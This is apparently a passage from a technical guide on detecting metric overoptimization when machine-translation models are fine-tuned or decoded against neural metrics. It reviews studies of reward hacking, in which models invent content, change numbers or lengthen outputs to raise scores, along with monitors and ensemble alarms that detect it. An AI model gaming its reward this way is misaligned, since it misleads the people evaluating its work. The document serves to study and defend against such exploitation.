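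COMET rose by almost 2 points among outputs with unchanged chrF, so the relationship between the two scores had also shifted. Choosing by BLEURT had a similar but weaker effect on this relationship. COMET's average fell slightly in that experiment, so the average alone could not show that COMET scores were too high for these outputs' chrF scores.

This pattern doesn't prove exploitation, because ordinary selection effects and freer wording also produce one-sided disagreement.

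Human ratings are a better standard, and Pombal and colleagues repeated the analysis with WMT24 ratings for English to Chinese. They compared GPT-4, which raters had ranked first, and a large Tower-v2 model, which used COMET for MBR decoding, with four weaker systems that hadn't used COMET. COMET's relationship with the human scores was distorted for Tower in the same way as its relationship with chrF had been. This is stronger evidence of inflated scores, but GPT-4 and Tower differ in much more than their decoding. Ratings of Tower's greedy output would have isolated the effect of COMET.

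### Checking the reference and the source

Anyone reading outputs where chrF fell should first check that the reference is right. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the WMT evaluations in which raters also marked errors in the human references. In 2024 the best system outscored the reference in all three language pairs. Raters found at least one error in 42% of the English-to-German reference segments, 32% of the Japanese-to-Chinese ones and 19% of the English-to-Spanish ones. An output that corrects such an error may lose points on any metric that compares it with the reference.

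This applies to COMET too, even though it also receives the source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. Replacing the source lowered the average COMET score from 0.882 to 0.840, while replacing the reference lowered it to 0.446. The reference mattered about ten times as much as the source for COMET, 1.5 times as much for xCOMET and 1.3 times as much for MetricX-24.

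Gain and colleagues conclude that these metrics rely too heavily on the reference. For COMET this is hard to dispute, since a translation of the wrong sentence lost only 0.04 points. The smaller ratios are weaker evidence, because a translation that closely matches a reference is normally a good one, so it is reasonable to give that match some weight.

A team can use the same swap to test single outputs by rescoring each one with CometKiwi against an unrelated source. The score should drop sharply. If an output keeps a high score whatever the source, as a universal translation would, its score reflects only its fluency.

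### Checks that a program can run

Simple programs can catch many of the failures that neural metrics overlook, and they use little enough compute to run on every output. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) presents a test set for metrics built from some of these failures, including empty outputs and text in the wrong language or a mixture of languages.

| Check | Method | What it catches | Common false alarms |
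|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio | Divide output length by source length | Cut-off, padded or doubled translations | Headings, spelled-out abbreviations |
| Language identification | Classify each output, and each sentence of a long one | Wrong language or script | Very short outputs, lists of names |
| Copying | Count source words that reappear in the output | Untranslated passages | Names, technical terms |
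| Repetition | Look for repeated phrases within an output and identical outputs for different sources | Loops, universal translations | Sources that repeat themselves |
| Word alignment | Count words on each side that have no partner on the other | Added or missing content | Idioms, free paraphrase |
| Numbers | Extract the figures from source and output and compare them | Changed dates and amounts | "15" written as "fifteen" |
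| Names | Find names with a recognition program and compare them | Swapped or misspelled names | Different spellings of one name |

The false alarms make a single flag weak evidence, but they should affect the old and new models about equally. The team should therefore run each check on both models and compare the rates. If the number check flags 3% of the outputs from each model, most of the flags are probably harmless. If the rate rises from 3% to 8%, someone should read the new cases. False alarms can still increase if the new model's style changes, for example if it writes more numbers as words.

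### Finding what a metric overlooks

The list includes checks for numbers and names mainly because of *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022), which used MBR decoding to find errors that a metric fails to penalize. If MBR decoding uses a metric to choose among 100 sampled translations and often selects one with an error that most of the samples don't contain, the metric probably gives that error too little weight.

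They tried this with small models that translated between German and English. In one example, a musician left a band in 1970, but the translation selected using COMET gave the year as 1980. In another, President Tebboune became "Tebboene". To see how common such errors were, they extracted the numbers from each source and output and calculated a matching score, which falls when numbers are missing or added. They then read every apparent error to separate real mistakes from false alarms. They used beam search as a baseline.

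| How the output was chosen | Number match, German to English | Number match, English to German | Numbers that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | not counted |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 4.4% |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 4.6% |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 version | 90.3 | 89.1 | 7.2% |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 version | 82.4 | 77.1 | 16.6% |

About 3% of numbers were wrongly flagged as errors with each type of metric, so the higher error rates for COMET were real. Names are harder to check automatically. Even two professional translations of the same German texts scored only 74 when matched on people's names.

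Amrhein and Sennrich also inserted errors into correct translations and measured how much the 2020 version's score fell. From German to English, replacing one number with another lowered the score by 0.064, replacing a name lowered it by 0.122, and replacing a random noun lowered it by 0.320. The scores of two good human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111. A wrong number therefore changed the score less than an ordinary difference in wording did, so a quadrant plot would not reveal the error.

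They tried to correct COMET by training it on such errors, adding about 61,000 examples with changed numbers and names to its training data. This raised the number match to 92.7 and 90.2, still below that of beam search. They suspect that the pretrained encoder represents different numbers too similarly for later training to separate them.

These versions of COMET are old, and the newer evidence is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues report that metrics still handle names poorly. When they swapped the names in the references, xCOMET and MetricX-24 scored the same translation higher in about a quarter of cases. However, the swap also raised chrF by an average of 43 points, which a few wrong names can't explain. The altered references may have differed from the originals in other ways, so the test doesn't clearly show how well newer metrics detect a wrong name.

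Both the metrics and the programs miss some errors. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* reports that every metric it tested gave shuffled words and unrelated text lower scores than the real translation. But metrics missed wrong tenses, wrong titles, and ancient words translated in their modern sense. None of the checks in the list would reliably catch these either, so a person who knows the source language has to read some of the outputs.

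### Length and other misleading cues

A metric can also respond to features that have little to do with quality, and length is the best documented. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined consecutive segments of professionally edited translations into longer passages. As passages grew from one segment to five, scores from all six reference-free metrics in the study fell in all ten language pairs. On a 100-point scale, MetricX-24 scores fell by 4 to 8 points and CometKiwi scores by 1.5 to 5.6.

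The study treats the edited translations as free of errors, whereas Kim and colleagues, who used the same collection, describe them as good but imperfect. A longer passage is more likely to contain a mistake, so part of the fall may be justified. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained MetricX to predict errors per unit of length, the bias shrank for longer passages. This supports their explanation that the original training data contained too few long translations without errors.

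Their other experiment, which is more relevant to fine-tuning, used pairs of translations of the same text that differed in length but that two professional annotators had independently judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric should score the shorter one higher half the time. On the 91 German-to-English pairs, xCOMET did so 68% of the time, MetricX-24 63% and CometKiwi 60%, while the LLM judge Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no bias toward either length. But across all languages, Gemini scored the longer translation higher in almost 60% of pairs.

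The German-to-English team used all three of these trained metrics to build its model, so the training may have rewarded brevity. To test this, the team can split the outputs into those that became shorter and those that stayed about the same length. If CometKiwi scores rose only for the shorter ones, length bias is a likely cause, unless the old model's translations were too long.

Length isn't the only misleading cue. To find out how much metrics depend on such cues in general, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues built three sentinel metrics that lack the information needed to judge a translation (*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, 2024). One receives only the source, one only the reference and one only the output. Like COMET, all three were trained on WMT ratings.

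The source-only sentinel can't detect translation errors, yet on Chinese to English it tracked human ratings better than COMET when the comparison mixed translations of different sentences. It had presumably learned which sentences are hard to translate. Its scores correlated at 0.75 with those of the strongest xCOMET version, which correlated at only 0.65 with the human ratings. When Perrella and colleagues compared only translations of the same source, the source-only sentinel dropped to the bottom, because it gives them all the same score.

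Quadrant analysis already has this protection because it always compares two translations of the same sentence. But features of the output, such as fluency or length, can still distort the comparison. The output-only sentinel, the same kind of control metric that outranked CometKiwi at WMT25, can help detect this. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) found that the sentinel's rank among competing metrics varied from 6th to 16th depending on how the study calculated agreement with raters. If a fine-tuned model gains as much on the sentinel as on CometKiwi, relative to each metric's usual spread, the CometKiwi gain may come mostly from smoother language.

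### Correcting an inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a method, MintAdjust, for estimating what the optimized metric would have scored without the optimization. It needs no human ratings:

1. Collect translations from one or more systems that no metric influenced.
2. Score them with the optimized metric and with several others. In the main experiment, the optimized metric was COMET and the others were chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
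3. Train a random forest to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, here 1,000, each trained on a different random sample of the data.
4. Score the affected system's outputs with the other metrics and let the forest predict their COMET scores.
5. Use the predictions in place of the real COMET scores. The experiment did this for every competing system, which kept the comparison on one scale.

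If a translation has a COMET score of 0.90 but its other scores are typical of translations at 0.86, the method replaces 0.90 with roughly 0.86.

They tested it on the WMT24 entry that used COMET for MBR decoding. The measure was soft pairwise accuracy, which compares a metric's confidence that one system is better than another with the raters' confidence. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$, it is

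$$1 - \left|p^{h}_{ij} - p^{m}_{ij}\right|,$$

where $p^h_{ij}$ is the p-value from a test on the human ratings and $p^m_{ij}$ the p-value from the same test on the metric's scores. The table gives averages over 11 language pairs, first for all comparisons that involve the affected entry and then for those with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Method | All comparisons | Strong systems only |
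|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AutoRank on single outputs | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The WMT24 organizers used AutoRank for their preliminary ranking. It rescales each metric's system averages to run from 1 to the number of systems, then averages the results across metrics. Pombal and colleagues added a version that first rescales the scores of individual outputs.

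MintAdjust comes first in both columns, but its lead over uncorrected COMET is only 0.0001 for all comparisons and 0.0071 for strong systems. The negligible overall lead is an average of larger changes in both directions, with a gain of 0.055 for English to Japanese and a loss of 0.098 for English to Ukrainian. Without Ukrainian, the average gain would have been about 0.010. Most of the gain among strong systems came from Japanese to Chinese, where the score rose from 0.218 to 0.266. A method that always gave a p-value of 0.5 would have scored at least 0.5 there, so even the corrected scores gave high confidence to wrong rankings.

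The gain is small partly because selecting by COMET also inflates xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi, so the forest predicts inflated scores from inflated inputs. Even a perfect prediction would contain COMET's normal errors, because the forest is trained to reproduce COMET's normal scores. There was also little to correct in the easier comparisons, where the affected entry really was better than most of its competitors.

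The choice of metrics mattered more than the correction. With only reference-based metrics as inputs, MintAdjust reached 0.8512, and training it on all the other systems raised this to 0.8656. But with the same metrics, the single-output version of AutoRank reached 0.8457 without training. These results are the best of several combinations on one test set, so results on a new project are likely to be lower.

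For a team with one fine-tuned model, MintAdjust is probably more useful for finding suspicious outputs than for producing a corrected average. The team can train the forest on the old model's outputs, use it to predict COMET scores for the new model's outputs, and read those whose real scores are furthest above the predictions. This method uses several held-out metrics at once, while a quadrant plot uses only one.

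### Ten outputs, from scores to verdict

Suppose the German-to-English team draws ten source sentences at random and compares the old and new translations. COMET changes are in points of 0.01.

| Output | COMET | chrF | Automated checks | What a bilingual reader finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +4 | Clear | Better word choice |
| 2 | +1 | +3 | Number | False alarm: "12" became "twelve" |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | Clear | No real difference |
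| 4 | −2 | −3 | Clear | Slightly clumsier |
| 5 | +2 | −5 | Clear | Freer and more natural |
| 6 | +1 | −4 | Clear | Freer, equally good |
| 7 | +2 | −2 | Number | "1.5 million" became "15 million" |
| 8 | +3 | −18 | Length, alignment | Invented second sentence |
| 9 | −1 | +2 | Clear | No real difference |
| 10 | +2 | −8 | Clear | Correct where the reference is wrong |

COMET rises by 1 point on average and chrF falls by 3. The two metrics move in the same direction on only four of the ten outputs, and in five of the other six, COMET rises while chrF falls. An ordinary improvement would split the disagreements far more evenly, so those five outputs (5, 6, 7, 8 and 10) deserve the closest reading.

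The reader finds that three of them, outputs 5, 6 and 10, are as good as before or better. The wording of outputs 5 and 6 has moved away from the reference, and the reference for output 10 is faulty. Outputs 7 and 8 are clearly worse. Output 8 alone accounts for more than half of the average fall in chrF. Output 7's chrF hardly changed, so it would be easy to miss without the number check.

The two bad outputs got worse, yet they contributed 5 of the 10 COMET points that the sample gained. The other 5 points could reflect real improvement, since most of the remaining outputs are as good as before or better.

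The team shouldn't release the model or dismiss the training as a failure on this evidence. Ten outputs are too few to estimate the rate of serious errors, because finding two gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. The team should next run the number, length and alignment checks on all 1,000 outputs from both models. If the new model has more confirmed errors, the team should remove similar errors from its preference pairs and train again. If the counts are about the same, outputs 7 and 8 were probably unrepresentative, and the lower chrF mostly reflects freer wording.

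## Using disagreement as an alarm during training

The German-to-English team found its two bad outputs only after training, when it could fix them only by training again. It might have noticed them earlier by scoring every checkpoint with a held-out metric and looking for the point where that score diverged from the training metric's.

In exact terms, the team scores each checkpoint's outputs for the same sentences with the optimized metric A and a held-out metric B. It then calculates the shortfall

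$$G_t = \beta\,\Delta A_t - \Delta B_t,$$

where $\Delta A_t$ and $\Delta B_t$ are the changes since the start of training and $\beta$ is the covariance ratio from the selection rule. The first term is the rise in B that ordinary selection on A would produce. If $G_t$ exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand, the team stops the run or investigates.

A team can also watch the spread of scores among several reward models, or compare the model's behaviour with that of an earlier, trusted version. Any of these alarms can miss exploitation or go off when nothing is wrong.

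### The curve behind the idea

An alarm is most useful if quality first rises and then falls gradually, because that leaves time to stop training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured such curves in 2022. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller reward models. The researchers then optimized GPT-3 models against these smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

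They measured distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning respectively. Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the covariance ratio, how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down later. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n formula passed a demanding test. The researchers chose it using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

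For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a reinforcement learning run that lasts 50% too long would keep about 89% of its best gain. An alarm can therefore be a little late without doing much harm.

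In this experiment, the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty's effect was like stopping earlier, so it didn't replace the alarm.

The same shape appears in preference tuning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods like DPO, which don't train a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. So teams that tune on preference pairs, as the German-to-English team did, can also overoptimize.

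Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the models trained on them had 0.6 to 4 billion. The achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

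where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimization brings no more real gain. More data raises this limit very slowly. Ignoring constants, ten times as many comparisons, 100,000 instead of 10,000, would raise the best possible gain by only 12%. The fit was very good (R² between 97% and 99%), but the constants depend on the task, so a team can't use the formula to calculate its own stopping point.

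These curves show what an ideal alarm would detect. The gold model produced the labels, so it was right by definition, whereas a real held-out metric makes mistakes. The 2022 paper also warns that real reward models may be strongly correlated with each other, and that its setup leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

### Held-out judges during training

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared two evaluators as possible alarms on the same training runs. The runs tuned models for summarization and dialogue on reward models built from T5, an older Google language model. One evaluator was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human preferences. The other was PaLM 2, which was prompted to judge which of two answers was better and was never trained on those preferences.

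In the reinforcement learning runs, PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the models moved away from their starting point. The larger T5 model judged the results more favorably. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can overestimate quality when it was trained on the same data as the reward model. The German-to-English team would have this problem if it used COMET to monitor training on xCOMET.

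In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. Their reward model, trained to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of the untuned Qwen model, did so with 99.5% accuracy. During reinforcement learning, the reward kept rising and output length looked normal, but by GPT-4o's scores, the gap between the model's translations and GPT-4o's first narrowed and then widened. The model had learned to add content that wasn't in the source.

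GPT-4o was judging the model's translations against its own, so it probably favoured its own. But a constant bias can't explain why the gap first shrank and then grew, so the warning looks real. The reward model's 99.5% accuracy was weak evidence of how it would score text that the translation model learned to write later.

The best judge also depends on the translation direction. Gehrmann tested how often judges pick the translation that people had rated higher, using pairs that are hard to tell apart. From German to English, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time and CometKiwi 59%. From English to Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time and GPT-4o 80%. Newer judges should do better than GPT-4o, but a team still needs figures for its own direction.

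Some developers now have a judge apply a rubric, a list of specific criteria, instead of giving one general preference. A team can then plot each criterion separately and notice if accuracy falls while fluency rises, even when the overall score stays flat. A model can also exploit a rubric, so if the rubric supplies the reward, the team needs a separate measure as the alarm.

### Spread within an ensemble

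Instead of reserving one metric, a team can train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Suppose each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors correlate at $\rho$. Averaging $k$ models leaves an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right),$$

while the expected variance among the models' scores is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With five models and $\rho = 0.5$, averaging removes 40% of the error variance, and no number of additional models can remove more than half. The spread reflects only the errors that the models don't share. If all of them overrate the same bad output, it stays small.

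In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that spread does grow when training exploits individual reward models. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and again used a larger model as the gold standard. In a more realistic version, they also made 25% of the preference labels wrong. When they used reinforcement learning to optimize the average of the five scores, the variance among the scores rose almost threefold with correct labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones.

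They also put the disagreement into the reward, either by using the lowest of the five scores or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average:

$$R = \bar{r} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_5).$$

With best-of-n selection among up to 12,500 answers, both methods prevented overoptimization. The ensembles' final results were better than those of single reward models by about 30% when the labels were correct and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

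When Coste and colleagues penalized the variance across the five reward models, it rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. That small increase could mean the model had stopped exploiting individual reward models, but it could also mean training had moved on to errors that all five shared. The variance can therefore no longer serve as an alarm once the reward includes it.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors. For each task and model size, they built 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained networks five times. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. For Reddit summaries, the largest models had a 90.0%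 win rate over the starting model with the first kind of ensemble, 87.3% with the second, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

Even the better ensembles went wrong after reinforcement learning:

- About half of the dialogue answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that these summaries shared with the post also doubled.
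- News summaries tuned for factual accuracy became shorter.
- These news summaries also contained fewer numbers, which made them less specific.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so the spread in their scores did not reveal a problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models removes independent errors but not errors they all share.

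The two 2023 papers tested different things, so their results only seem to contradict each other. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on labels from a gold model, and their ensembles matched that model's scores better. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and also examined the outputs for odd patterns. The second setup is closer to a translation team's situation. COMET and xCOMET resemble the weaker kind of ensemble because their training data overlap and their encoders are related.

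A team could track agreement among its existing metrics during training, without building new reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five outputs per source every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training continued, most clearly when the KL penalty was small. But falling agreement isn't always a bad sign, because metrics also agree less when the outputs they compare are close in quality.

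### Unusual behaviour as a warning

An alarm can also ignore quality scores and instead detect when the model behaves differently from one that people have checked. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using simulations of road traffic and of a COVID outbreak. In one traffic task, the reward was the average speed of the cars, although the real goal was short commutes. Larger models learned to stop a car on the slip road so that it never merged, which let traffic on the main road move faster but kept the stopped car's passengers from completing their commute.

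In four of the nine tasks, real performance dropped suddenly once the model passed a certain size. Most of the flawed rewards were positively correlated with the real goal, so a positive correlation before training does not protect against such drops. The drops occurred between models of different sizes, not between checkpoints of one run, but they are still a reason not to rely on the smooth curves of 2022. In He and colleagues' translation experiments, wrong-language outputs also surged late in training.

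Pan and colleagues gave each detector a trusted model, and the detector measured how far another model's choices differed from the trusted model's at each step. The table shows how often a detector gave a problematic model a higher score than an acceptable one; chance would give 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two measures of the distance between probability distributions.

| Task | Average distance, Jensen–Shannon | Average distance, Hellinger | Range of distances, Hellinger |
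|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector did badly on at least one task, and nobody could have known in advance which detector to trust. The test was also easier than real use, because it left out models whose performance was ambiguous. The percentages are rough because there were only 10 to 23 models per task.

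For text, the usual equivalent is to track the KL divergence from the starting model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, considers this insufficient because some exploits, such as adopting a flattering tone, barely change the output distribution. A harmless change of style can also produce a large divergence and raise a false alarm. Specific measures, such as the share of outputs that contain lists or are in the wrong language, are easier to interpret, but they only catch problems that someone thought to measure.

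*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) tests the metric alongside the model. According to the survey, a program makes controlled changes to the outputs during training, some to their format and some to their meaning. If the score changes a lot when the formatting changes but little when the meaning is damaged, recent gains may come from exploitation. A translation team could change the quotation marks in one copy of each output and a number in another. If xCOMET changes as much for the quotation marks as for the number, a rise in xCOMET is weak evidence of better accuracy.

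*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked a learned precursor of exploitation inside the model across checkpoints. The precursor appeared before any visible exploitation and helped forecast when exploitation would start and how severe it would become, beyond what could be predicted from the current rate of exploitation. The precursor could still be elicited after a better reward had suppressed the visible behaviour. If this holds for translation, a team could act before the outputs get worse.

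*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) adds such monitors to the reward. After training, they still flagged nearly all of 278 exploiting responses, with few false alarms among 275 normal ones. This is encouraging because training against a monitor could have taught the model to evade it. But the test reused a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't show whether the monitors would detect new exploits. About half of the responses were also exploits, a much higher share than normal. If 2 of 1,000 translations were exploits and a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about ten false flags and at most two correct ones.

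### How often the alarm would be right

Disagreement between metrics cannot warn a team about errors the metrics share. In the MetricX experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, five COMET-family metrics rose although raters judged the translations worse, so a team monitoring any of those five would have seen no warning.

Harmless rewording can also trigger a false alarm. If BLEU had been the held-out metric, the alarm would have stopped ALMA-R's training, even though raters preferred its Chinese-to-English translations.

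How much an alarm means also depends on how common exploitation is. Suppose that 20% of training runs involve exploitation, and that the alarm goes off in 80% of those and in 30% of the others. These rates are invented. Of 100 runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No exploitation | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Only 16 of the 40 alarms are correct, so an alarm doubles the probability of exploitation from 20% to 40%. That justifies reading some outputs but not discarding the model. The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example, because it lowers the probability to about 7%.

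Reducing false alarms would help more than catching every exploited run. If the alarm went off in all 20 exploited runs, 45% of alarms would be correct. If it still went off in only 16 of them but the false alarm rate fell from 30% to 10%, the share of correct alarms would be 67%.

A second alarm helps if its mistakes have different causes. If it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first and is independent of it, exploitation is present in 64% of the runs where both go off. BLEU and chrF wouldn't be independent, because the same rewording lowers both. An LLM judge and a program that checks numbers would come closer.

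None of the studies described here measured these rates for a held-out metric across translation or summarization runs. Pan and colleagues' detectors come from simulations, and the 2026 monitors classified single responses. To measure the rates properly, someone would have to run many fine-tuning jobs, have people rate every final model, and count the alarms. A team that does many runs could collect this record over time if people also checked some of the runs that triggered no alarm.

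### Moving the held-out metric into the reward

When an alarm goes off, an obvious fix is to add the held-out metric to the reward. Several translation projects have combined metrics from the start. MT-R1-Zero (2025), a translation model, was trained by reinforcement learning with a lexical and a neural reward together. Kovacs and colleagues used several metrics at once in MBR decoding, and human raters judged the results better than those from a single metric.

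Combining metrics changes how far each one can safely rise. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied this with GPT-2, a small early language model, continuing everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, a lexical metric that also accepts synonyms. The other measured whether a reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. The evaluation score averaged several other measures of wording and variety.

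In one study, optimizing either of two rewards alone made the evaluation score rise and then fall. The reward's value at that peak is called its proxy point. A surface fitted to predict the evaluation score from both rewards together had its highest point at different values from the two separate peaks. A team that finds a safe limit for xCOMET when optimizing it alone therefore can't assume that the same limit holds after adding BLEU to the reward.

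This evidence is thin because the highest point is on the fitted surface, and no run had reached it. The evaluation score was itself an average of automatic metrics. But the reasoning is sound, because two correlated rewards rise together and each can push the other past the point where it is useful.

To deal with this, Moskovitz and colleagues adjust the weights during training so that each reward reaches its proxy point but doesn't exceed it. Finding those points requires using the evaluation score repeatedly, so the score influences training and is no longer held out.

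RIVAL shows both the benefit and the cost of adding BLEU. After each round of reinforcement learning, Li, Yu and colleagues retrained the reward model to distinguish the current model's translations from stronger ones, then trained the translation model against the updated version. In a second series of runs, the reward model also learned to predict BLEU, and this prediction became part of the reward. CometKiwi was held out in both series. These are the results for English to Chinese:

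| | BLEU, without BLEU reward | CometKiwi, without BLEU reward | BLEU, with BLEU reward | CometKiwi, with BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.50 | 65.41 | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| First round | 33.34 | 69.64 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| Second round | 31.74 | 70.83 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| Third round | 30.14 | 71.91 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

Without the BLEU reward, BLEU fell by 3.2 points after the first round while CometKiwi rose by 2.3. Of the two metrics, only BLEU would have triggered an alarm. Li, Yu and colleagues interpret this as the model freely exploring different wording while keeping the meaning. That is possible, but no human ratings of these translations confirm it or rule it out.

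With the BLEU reward, BLEU rose by almost 8 points over the starting model, but this is weak evidence of improvement because training now optimized BLEU directly. CometKiwi is better evidence. It ended 0.7 points higher than without the BLEU reward, and 0.3 points higher from Chinese to English. So adding the reward doesn't seem to have done harm on these language pairs, and it may have helped slightly. However, BLEU can no longer be used to detect exploitation. That leaves CometKiwi as the only held-out metric, and it often scores fluent text too high.

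Testing on text that training doesn't cover provides another check. Li, Yu and colleagues also tested translation between English and German, which training didn't include. Both BLEU and CometKiwi fell below the starting model's scores in both directions. CometKiwi fell slightly further with the BLEU reward than without it, so the small advantage on the trained languages didn't carry over.

Teams update the reward model during training to close loopholes as they appear. The 2022 scaling study predicted that, under simplifying assumptions, dividing a run into $k$ rounds with a fresh reward model each time would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. RIVAL's subtitle results were mixed. GPT-4o's accuracy score rose to 3.28 in the second round and fell to 3.06 in the third, while CometKiwi rose slightly from 66.27 to 66.49. A changing reward also makes monitoring harder, because scores from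 different versions of the reward model aren't on the same scale. The team needs a fixed held-out metric to compare the rounds.

### A protocol for the next run

Suppose the German-to-English team trains again and keeps xCOMET as its source of preference labels. It could use the alarm as follows:

1. **Reserve two judges.** One LLM judge scores the checkpoints. The other, from a different developer, stays unused until training ends, because the first is no longer held out once its scores decide when to stop. The team also tracks chrF, but treats a fall in chrF alone as a reason to read outputs and not to stop.
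2. **Estimate the normal relationship.** Before training, the team scores a few hundred sets of candidate translations with xCOMET and the first judge. With both in standard deviations, $\beta$ is their correlation.
3. **Do control runs.** The team fine-tunes the same starting model ten times with different random seeds, for the same number of steps, on ordinary translations that no metric selected. It calculates the shortfall at every checkpoint and notes the largest value in each run.
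4. **Set the threshold** at the largest of these ten values. If the new run differs from the controls only by chance, it has a 1 in 11 probability of exceeding the threshold. With three control runs the probability is 1 in 4.
5. **Count known failures** at every checkpoint with the automated checks, and compare the counts with those of the starting model.

Using each run's largest shortfall matters because checking more often creates more chances for a false alarm. If each of 30 checkpoints had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run would be 45%. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but the controls automatically account for this.

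Plain fine-tuning may change the model's style less than preference tuning does, so the real false alarm rate is probably higher than 1 in 11. Earlier preference-tuned runs that human raters found harmless would make better controls, if the team has any.

In an invented example, the correlation between xCOMET and the judge is 0.5, and the threshold is 0.12 standard deviations. At the twelfth checkpoint, xCOMET has risen by 0.40, so the judge's score should have risen by about 0.20. It has risen by only 0.05, and the shortfall of 0.15 is above the threshold.

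The team then pauses the run and keeps all its checkpoints. It first rescores both models on one installation, in case there was a scoring error. Next it compares the twelfth checkpoint with the last one below the threshold, using the quadrant plot and the automated checks. A bilingual reader also looks at the outputs where the metrics disagree most, plus a random sample.

If the reader finds invented content or changed numbers, the team goes back to the earlier checkpoint, removes preference pairs that reward those errors, and resumes training. If the new translations are only worded more freely, the team resumes the run and records the false alarm. If the reader can't tell, human raters can compare the two checkpoints' translations blind.

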